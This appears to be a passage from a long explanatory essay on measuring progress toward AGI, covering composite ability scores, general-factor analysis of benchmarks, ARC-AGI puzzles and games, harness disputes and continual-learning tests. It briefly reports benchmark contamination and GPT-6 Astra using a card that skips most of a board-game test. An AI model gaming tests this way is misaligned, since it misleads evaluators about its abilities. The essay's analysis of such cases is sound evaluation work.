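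Fourati's measure can still show which improvement would help most. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that differed only in scoring 30% for memory storage. By the formulas above, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A developer trying to raise the arithmetic mean could gain the same three points with full marks for rhythm, musical judgement and speech sounds.

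A high score on the combined measure is also only as meaningful as the tests that go into it. Fourati applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 67%. This is almost three times GPT-5's score, but it doesn't show that Gemini was almost three times as close to AGI, because none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model can keep learning over weeks, the weakness that pulled down GPT-5's score.

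### One ability or several

Both scores treat the ten abilities as separate. But if AI systems have a general factor like human *g*, the abilities might rise together, and a gap in one would be temporary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for such a factor by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected the published scores of 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers had reported only 42% of the possible scores, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five of the most common tests. The five tests cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

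Krakauer's method, principal component analysis, is closely related to factor analysis. It treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension for each test, finds the line along which the points are most spread out, and calculates how much of the total spread lies along that line. If models that did better on one test always did better on the others by a matching amount, the line would account for 100% of the spread. If five tests were unrelated, it would account for only about 20%. In people's test scores, it usually accounts for between 40% and 60%.

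The figure for the 19 models was 90%. Most of these models differ in age as well as ability, which could explain why their general factor looks much stronger than people's. Newer models are better at nearly everything because developers have more computing power, more data and better methods. A collection of cars from 1920 to 2020 would show a similar general factor for speed, comfort and safety.

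To deal with this, Krakauer first worked out how fast scores on each test rose over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the trend. The figure fell to 77%, and scores on all ten pairs of tests still tended to rise and fall together. Krakauer then compared models released at about the same time. The first factor accounted for 92% of the differences among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. This drop is the "fall" in the paper's title. Krakauer attributes it to specialisation, as companies stopped simply building larger versions of the same design and began to use different methods.

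With only seven models in each period, a few unusual ones could account for much of the change. The tests were also becoming too easy, with the average score rising from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When all the models score near the top of a test, the differences between them are partly due to chance, which weakens the link between their scores on that test and on others. A figure of 64% for models released after September 2024 is even less reliable, because it comes from four models and four tests.

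The evidence for a second factor is no stronger. Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how large a factor could appear by chance. In all seven analyses that had enough models, only the first factor was larger than chance could explain.

Krakauer also removed the first factor and examined what was left. Competition mathematics and graduate science were positively related, as were programming and school arithmetic, while most other pairs were negatively related. Krakauer reads this as a trade-off, in which models improve at one kind of task at the expense of another. The two groups may be real, but the negative relationships are not good evidence of a trade-off, because the calculation produces negative relationships by itself. All five tests contribute almost equally to the first factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model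 that is above average on one test has to be below average on others. With five tests, this alone would give an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

AI models seem to have one strong general ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. But this is weak evidence that the remaining gaps will close by themselves, because factor analysis detects only differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and when every model scores zero on a test, those scores can't correlate with scores on other tests. None of Krakauer's five core tests measures hearing, movement or memory over days.

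If AI had only one underlying ability, proto-AGI would probably be a brief stage, because a better model would be better at everything and its weakest skills would reach human level soon after the others. If AI had several, a system could be far above most people in some fields and still be unable to do ordinary things in others until somebody solved each problem separately. Partial generality could then last for years, even with rapid progress on most benchmarks.

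The change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fits the second picture better. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and mathematics from 4 to 10, while the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not rise. Two models are limited evidence, however, and the coarse scoring could have hidden small gains. Having several abilities does not guarantee a long wait either. If Khoja and Hiscott are right that only memory storage needs a new idea, one discovery could end the stage suddenly.

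## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games, which test learning of new tasks

GPT-5 lost only 1 point out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale for failing to work out an unstated card-sorting rule. The AI researcher François Chollet would give that kind of learning far more weight. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill alone is a poor sign of it.

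His reason is that developers can "buy" skill. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any standard at one task and still be unable to do anything else. DeepMind's Agent57, for example, bought its mastery of Atari games with the equivalent of 42 years of play. In simplified form, Chollet's measure gives a system this much credit for a task:

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

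Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond anything the system has met. Prior knowledge is what the system already knew that helps with the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. The full formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten thousand. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Chollet defined its terms by the length of the shortest computer program for a job, and no general method can find that length.

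He therefore published a practical substitute, a set of puzzles he named the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, the first of three versions.

### From the first puzzles to saturation

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one of the public puzzles, the first grid of each pair has wandering green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that some black squares have turned yellow. The rule is to fill every black area that green completely encloses. Black squares that touch green from outside a closed loop stay black, and so does the space behind a line with a gap. In one pair, the squares of some loops touch only at the corners, and the space inside still turns yellow, so touching at the corners is enough to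 close a loop. The only idea a solver needs is that a shape can have an inside, which requires no schooling.

People find such puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. Machines did badly for five years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried vast numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models helped little, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

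OpenAI's o3 was an early reasoning model, a type that works through many steps before it answers. In December 2024, it scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. These scores were strong evidence that an AI system could solve puzzles it had not seen, although OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds on average, up from 30 for the first version. OpenAI's o3 scored only about 3%, but scores again rose quickly. In early December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had the best score of any commercial model, 37.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% later that month, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026. The average person scores about 60%, though *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*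 points out that it is unclear which puzzles this figure covers.

Google's Gemini 3 had evidently seen many ARC puzzles in training. When ARC Prize tested it, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the right colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles, though the prompt had given only numbers and had not mentioned ARC. ARC Prize believes that developers, on purpose or by accident, had trained models on such a dense sample of possible puzzles that the models hardly needed to work out anything new. The colour references show that Gemini knew the format, but we can't tell from them how many answers depended on practice.

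Some narrow systems also do surprisingly well. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, far fewer than Gato has, reached 36% on a contest leaderboard. Neither system is close to being a proto-AGI, so a moderate score on these puzzles is weak evidence of generality.

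### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. It has 135 small games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its contest.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. A player may have up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

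The designers wanted to keep outside knowledge from helping players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, says the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. The designers also had a program press buttons at random and, except for the easy first level, accepted a level only if this would succeed less than once in 10,000 tries.

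The games test four abilities, and the public game cd82 shows how they work together. One key rotates a container and another applies paint. The goal is to reproduce the pattern shown at the top left of the screen.

- Exploration is pressing the keys to find out what they do.
- Modelling is working out that the container's direction determines where the paint goes.
- Goal-setting is realising that the pattern is something to copy.
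- Planning and execution is choosing the right order of turns and paint, and changing the plan if the result looks wrong.

A model that lacks any one of these four abilities will get stuck, even if it is good at the other three. The grid puzzles mainly tested the second.

### What people scored

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco, by the paper's count, to try 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game once, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

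ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says "Humans score 100%," which is misleading because it means only that each game was solved by some players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 (42%) of them. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. In the game cd82, 8 of 11 players finished, and two of the others never got past the second level.

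### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, since a system that understands a game quickly should need fewer of them. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, then

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is the median among people who finished the level. If an even number finished, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two.

Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 actions and a model takes 40. Its score for the level is (30/40)², or 56%. If it takes 60 actions, it gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the attempt at five times the baseline, or 150 actions, where the score would be 4%. A model that beats the baseline can score up to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*.

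Later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so the 56% on level three adds 3/21 × 56, or 8 percentage points, to the game's score. A model that never finishes the last level can get at most 15/21, or 71%. The total score is the average of the game scores.

By this measure, a player who finishes every level of every game at the median pace of the people who finished that level scores 100%. Few people could do that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the figure is consistent with ARC Prize's own completion rates.

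### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's pages give different scores for the models of March 2026. The announcement gave "frontier AI" a score of 0.26%. The paper's April 20 revision lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Between the two, ARC Prize relaxed the human baseline, which was originally the second-best of the ten players. The April figures are the ones to compare with later scores because they use the current formula. The new baseline can't fully explain the differences, though, because The Decoder reported 0.26% for GPT-5.4 in March, and an easier standard would not lower its score. ARC Prize may have run the model again.

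All of these scores are very low. A model that finished only the easy first level of every six-level game, and took twice as many actions as people to do it, would score 1.2%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records to find out what was going wrong. The models usually noticed what a key did but failed to build a theory of the game from it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found the key that rotates the container by the time it took its fourth action, and the key that applies paint by its sixth, but it never connected them with the pattern. Models also mistook new games for old ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as *Breakout*. They could also pass a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what clicking did, then kept the same wrong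 idea and failed the second level.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 raised the record to 1.5%, and scores then rose very quickly. The table gives results on the semi-private games, with ARC Prize's standard harness and with settings from the model's developer.

| Listed by ARC Prize | Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
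| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page does not specify which harness produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it must be the developer's, because Faisal gives 81.2% as its score on the standard harness. The standard harness also changed slightly around the time of Opus 4.8, when ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite models to keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The first row is therefore not perfectly comparable with the rest.

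Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as though the new model were 13 times better. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage did this. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

### Why one model has two scores

OpenAI had started the dispute over harnesses in July, when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. It found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

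OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and summarised older material when the record got too long, which is called compaction. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores come from different sets of games.

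Chollet responded that a harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" is not allowed, while general settings that any customer can use are fair. ARC Prize had good reason to forbid the first kind. In its own tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had built the harness around a few public games, so its success came partly from their own understanding of those games.

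From September, ARC Prize published both kinds of result. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the visible notes the model writes. Its other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features, which for GPT-6 Astra were the two settings from July.

With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with extra reasoning turned off, and ran about 3.7 times faster. Astra could clearly understand these games, and most of what it lacked in the standard harness was a record of its earlier thoughts.

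This makes the adapter the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize's human testers could remember their plans between moves without having to write them down, and the adapter gives the model something similar without giving it hints about the games. A person who forgot every thought between moves would probably score far below 48%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too, and it may be right.

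The standard harness is better for comparing companies because everyone gets the same interface. It also still separates the best models, which all score close to 100% with their own settings. It partly measures how well a model writes notes that it can use later.

Neither harness reproduces the human test exactly, because people see a picture while the models receive each screen as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize disagrees, citing the Duke result as evidence that models can read the screens well enough. Astra's near-perfect scores make it unlikely that the text format still holds back the best models, though it may have greatly lowered the scores of weaker ones.

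### How Astra played

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, set by the median person, on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. It found instead that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

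The comparison favors Astra somewhat. ARC Prize paid its testers to finish games, not to use few actions, and a person with 20 minutes may find it quicker to press a key than to think about what it would do. Astra could reason at length between actions without lowering its score. Still, players get experience of a game through their actions, and Chollet's definition is about needing little experience, so Astra meets it on these games.

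Astra's notes help to explain how. It turned each game into a compact code of its own, and ARC Prize found its notes more precise than those of other models. One note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing and which way it faces. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two mechanisms in the order Astra meant to make them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 had already put games into algebraic notation in July and had worked out equations for reflections. The models of the spring had rarely got this far. They saw that a key rotated an object but did not turn this into a rule they could plan with.

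ARC Prize's third harness let Astra run code, and the model wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. It approached the game much as a programmer would, but the human testers had no such help, so the results are weak evidence of how Astra compares with them.

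People are still much cheaper than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize's testers cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. If they solve 42% of games, as on the public set, that is about $35 per solution, a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize also estimated that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, but that comparison is less useful because it sets the cost of a person's energy alone against the retail price of running Astra.

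### Whether mastering the games amounts to general intelligence

ARC Prize regards the result as a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI, despite OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era". Its reservation is that the games are small and closed. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can trust a rule after seeing it work once or twice. Each game also has a fixed goal and a definite end. A new employee, by contrast, has to cope with colleagues who change their minds and instructions that turn out to be wrong, and may wait months to find out whether a decision was good.

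Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score 97.7% and 100% on the games.

The games also test only brief learning, since a model infers the rules during one game and does not have to remember them the next day. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly notes that "skill acquisition" in the grid puzzles means finding the rule of a single puzzle. The paper tests whether a model can then reuse that rule on closely related puzzles, which a correct answer to the first one does not guarantee.

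Developers could also have produced part of this skill by using the 25 public games to generate thousands of similar ones and training on them. ARC Prize made the private games different to guard against this, but outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data. The offline contest shows how much targeted work can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with a single graphics processor and nine hours of computing. It used an open Chinese model that learned each game by testing guesses and writing confirmed rules to files. Its high score came from many choices made for these benchmarks, including further training of the model, and no single component accounted for it.

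*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a broader objection, that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The objection is stronger now than when machines were failing the tests. Failing a game that ordinary people solve in ten minutes shows that a system lacks some ability, but a system that solves every such game may still lack abilities that the games don't test.

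Those who think AGI has arrived can reply that ARC Prize keeps raising the standard. After machines beat the first puzzles, it made harder ones, and after they beat those, it made games. In the spring of 2026 it published its human results and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If the gap between people and machines was proof that AGI had not arrived, it seems unfair to treat the closing of that gap as inconclusive.

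The complaint is fair about the slogan but weaker against the definition, which has not changed. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 games are a small sample of human skills. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But a definition that covers every human skill sets no point at which testing should stop, so ARC Prize could keep finding new gaps for as long as any exist. Legg's test has a similar difficulty, which he handles by setting a time limit on the search.

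The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. Most people can pick up an unfamiliar game, but few invent anything important, so a test of invention may be closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If ordinary testers also fail it, a low score will no longer show that a machine lacks an ability most people have.

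## Lasting memory and learning after training

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in one session, but most jobs take months to learn. Learning a job like that requires continual learning, which is probably the ability researchers name most often when they explain why present systems are not AGI.

### Why a released model does not learn on the job

Suppose a firm uses a language model as its accounts clerk. On Monday a manager tells it that one supplier's prices exclude tax. The correction goes into the model's context window, the text the model can take in at once, but doesn't change its weights. On Tuesday a new session starts with an empty window, and the model repeats the mistake unless the harness saved the correction and adds it to the new window.

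Even if the firm never ended the session, the model's context window would fill up. The largest windows of the leading models hold about a million tokens, and an agent fills them quickly because every document it opens and every step of its reasoning takes up space. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test in which models play a board game, they fill a 250,000-token allowance several times in one playthrough, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. At that rate, a month of full-time work would fill a million-token window at least 20 times. Each time, the harness has to replace the older text with a summary, and if the summary leaves out the tax rule, the model no longer has it.

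### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model so that the correction changes its weights. But the same weights also hold everything else the model knows, so training on new material can ruin old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights can show how training on new data makes earlier predictions worse. Suppose the model predicts how often a machine will break down each year by adding one weight if the machine has a motor and another if it has a cooling fan. Both weights start at zero. Machine A has a motor and a fan, and breaks down twice a year. Training on A raises both weights equally until they add up to 2, so each becomes 1. Machine B has a motor but no fan, and breaks down three times a year. Training next on B alone raises the motor's weight from 1 to 3 and leaves the fan's weight at 1. The model is now right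 about B, but it predicts 3 + 1 = 4 breakdowns a year for A instead of 2.

The model could have been right about both machines with a weight of 3 for the motor and −1 for the fan, and alternating between A and B during training would gradually have produced those weights. It forgot A only because the training data no longer included A.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, and when they then taught it to add 2, it soon lost the first set of sums. Bosch has the same problem with its maintenance models, which had to cover 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produce too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) found that continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared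 with alternatives such as ordinary further training. Those models are narrow, though, and a general model could forget far more.

### What each remedy can keep

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The exact wording of everything in the window | Anything beyond the limit |
| Notes and retrieval | Facts and procedures that the model wrote down | Whatever it did not write down or fails to look up, and skills that are hard to put into words |
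| Periodic retraining | Broad knowledge and skills, with nothing to reread | Events since the last training run, and private information that developers never received |
| Updating weights during use | Possibly both facts and skills, with nothing to reread | Older skills, if the update overwrites them |

Hendrycks and colleagues object that a long context uses a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and will not be enough for work that takes weeks. They suggest a separate memory module instead, such as a small set of extra weights that keeps changing while the main model stays fixed.

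Notes are cheaper, and people can read and correct them. With retrieval, the harness searches a store of notes and puts the relevant ones into the window, so the store can be much larger than the window. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the weakness of this approach with a saxophone lesson. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who has never held the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. The analogy is less convincing for office work, much of which people already hand over to each other in writing.

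Retraining does not require putting a lesson into words, because examples can change the weights directly. It has also become frequent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But a hospital that changes a drug procedure cannot wait two months for a model trained on the change, and may not want to send its records to the developer.

### A method that changes only a few weights

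The fan and motor example suggests that changing only the weights that matter for the new lesson could limit forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, tried this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025).

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through large blocks of weights that all take part in the calculation. Lin and colleagues used a model in which a memory layer replaces one of these blocks. The layer is a table of about a million slots, each with a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. For each token, the model produces a query *q*, finds the few dozen slots whose keys match it best, and adds up their values:

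output = Σ sᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value in slot *i*, and sᵢ increases with how well that slot's key matches the query. Because each token uses so few slots, changing one slot leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

The method then has to choose which slots to change. Some slots are active in nearly all text, perhaps because they help with grammar, and changing them would do widespread damage. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot by how much the new text uses it and how rarely ordinary text does:

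score of slot *i* = (share of uses in the new text) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

*B* is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of uses in the new text but appears in all 1,000 reference batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001/1001), which is zero. A second slot accounts for 0.5% of uses but appears in only 9 batches, so its score is 0.005 × log(1001/10), or about 0.023. Training changes the values in the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, so it would change the second slot but not the first.

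The researchers measured forgetting by teaching the model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions it could answer beforehand. Its score on these questions fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. It fell by 11% with the sparse method, although the model learned the new facts just as well.

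That is a large improvement, but an 11% loss is too much for a system that has to learn every day. If the model lost 11% of its remaining score in each of ten rounds of learning, it would keep only 31% of the original (0.89^10). The model was also small, with about a billion weights. In addition, a fact is easier to store in a few slots than a skill that draws on many parts of the network.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teaching a model new skills. The model is shown a worked example, which helps it answer better, and is then trained to give similar answers without the example. This in effect moves the lesson from the model's context into its weights. Because the model trains on answers in its own style, it is less likely to drift from what it already does well. It learned several skills in turn without getting worse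 at the earlier ones.

### Measuring improvement instead of ability

In October 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on tasks that any colleague could manage. Examples include recalling an address from earlier in the day, summarising the end of a novel draft from yesterday, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. A product that saves notes can now do some of these tasks, so the benchmarks of 2026 test whether a system gets better at its work with experience.

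A high score alone cannot show this, because a strong model may do well on the first day and learn nothing afterwards. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same series of problems. In one run it keeps its history, and in the other it starts afresh every time. Their measure is

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

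If a system earns 40% of the maximum without its history and 55% with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

One of the six tasks is to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that learns these quirks needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes its format, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Systems commonly kept an early mistaken belief despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

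Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, when its whole history was left in the context window. It gained 18.2% when it had to rely on a notepad instead. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with a memory system called Mem0 and 20.1% with plain context. The task series were also only tens of problems long, which favours plain context because the history mostly still fits in the window. Domain experts checked that the tasks were learnable, but the paper gives no human scores, so we don't know how far 25.4% is below what a person would gain.

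*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. It contains 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one, an engineer compares an old chip design with a newer version, diagnoses a fault, adapts the repair, gets it through a security review and writes a correction notice for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 28 of the 120 jobs, even with feedback and a second try.

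These figures are weaker evidence about learning than the exam's name suggests. An assignment passes only if the work meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. A system that got each item right 99% of the time would pass only about 76% of assignments (0.99^27). After one failure, all later assignments in that job also count as failures. On the assignments it reached after the first, Opus 5's pass rates were 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, without the steady decline that a failing memory might cause. The paper proposes wiping the harness's memory before each job to see how much retained experience contributes, but it includes neither that comparison nor a human baseline.

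### Ten rounds of a board game

Epoch AI's test has both a human baseline and a comparison with less practice. The test uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a game in which a player explores a wilderness and tries to reach up to 21 objectives. Injuries and tiredness remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player has less time. A model plays ten times, and only the better of its last two scores counts. It can keep notes, which are its main way of remembering details after the harness summarises earlier play.

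Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models did not improve across 30 playthroughs. An expert reached 20 objectives. The models kept losing cards to avoidable injuries and tried few different decks. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. This suggests that poor memory was only part of the problem, since the models also made poor use of someone else's good notes.

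Over the following month, Epoch paid 15 people to learn the game under similar conditions, and 13 of them stayed long enough for their results to count. The best player reached all 21 objectives. Epoch measures learning in models as the score after ten playthroughs minus the score from a run of only two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

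GPT-6 Astra complicated the results by finding a card that let it skip much of the game. According to Epoch AI, it got a perfect score in more than half its attempts. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned the card because the test was starting to measure whether a model could find one trick. The ban is reasonable, though finding such tricks is also part of getting good at a game.

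Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten playthroughs. The comparison with humans is slightly uneven. Epoch measures people's learning from their first two playthroughs to their last two, and people knew the early ones did not count, which could exaggerate how much they learned. If so, the models are even closer to humans. Fable also has an advantage over the other models, because Epoch lets it use nearly all of its context window.

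These results are the best evidence so far that a system with fixed weights can learn from practice. But ten playthroughs take a person 20 to 40 hours, about one working week, and the rules of the game never change.

### What the companies have released

The memory features in the leading products mostly work by saving notes. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, save memories and reusable procedures outside the model. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and found that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. A million-token window holds less than a thousandth of that, so the model must have relied on summaries and notes for nearly all of the thread.

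None of these features changes the model's weights. One reason for companies to be cautious about letting a model learn after release is that it would no longer be quite the model they tested. Epoch points out that it could acquire dangerous abilities through practice that it lacked during testing.

### Whether AGI needs continual learning

Hassabis thinks it does, and Legg seems to agree. In *From AGI to ASI*, Legg, Hutter and colleagues argue that enlarging today's kind of model will not be enough for AGI, and they list continual learning among the additions that researchers are trying. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complicated than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be approximate, so it has to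 keep updating it. Frequent new models would not satisfy them, because each is out of date in some respect as soon as someone deploys it in a particular place.

Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. But its published tests mainly addressed a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new during long training.

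Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects less difficulty. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, he said that models already learn within their context and that developers could train them to do this better, or even update their weights during a conversation. He saw "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". Khoja and Hiscott are a little less optimistic because they expect a solution to require a breakthrough.

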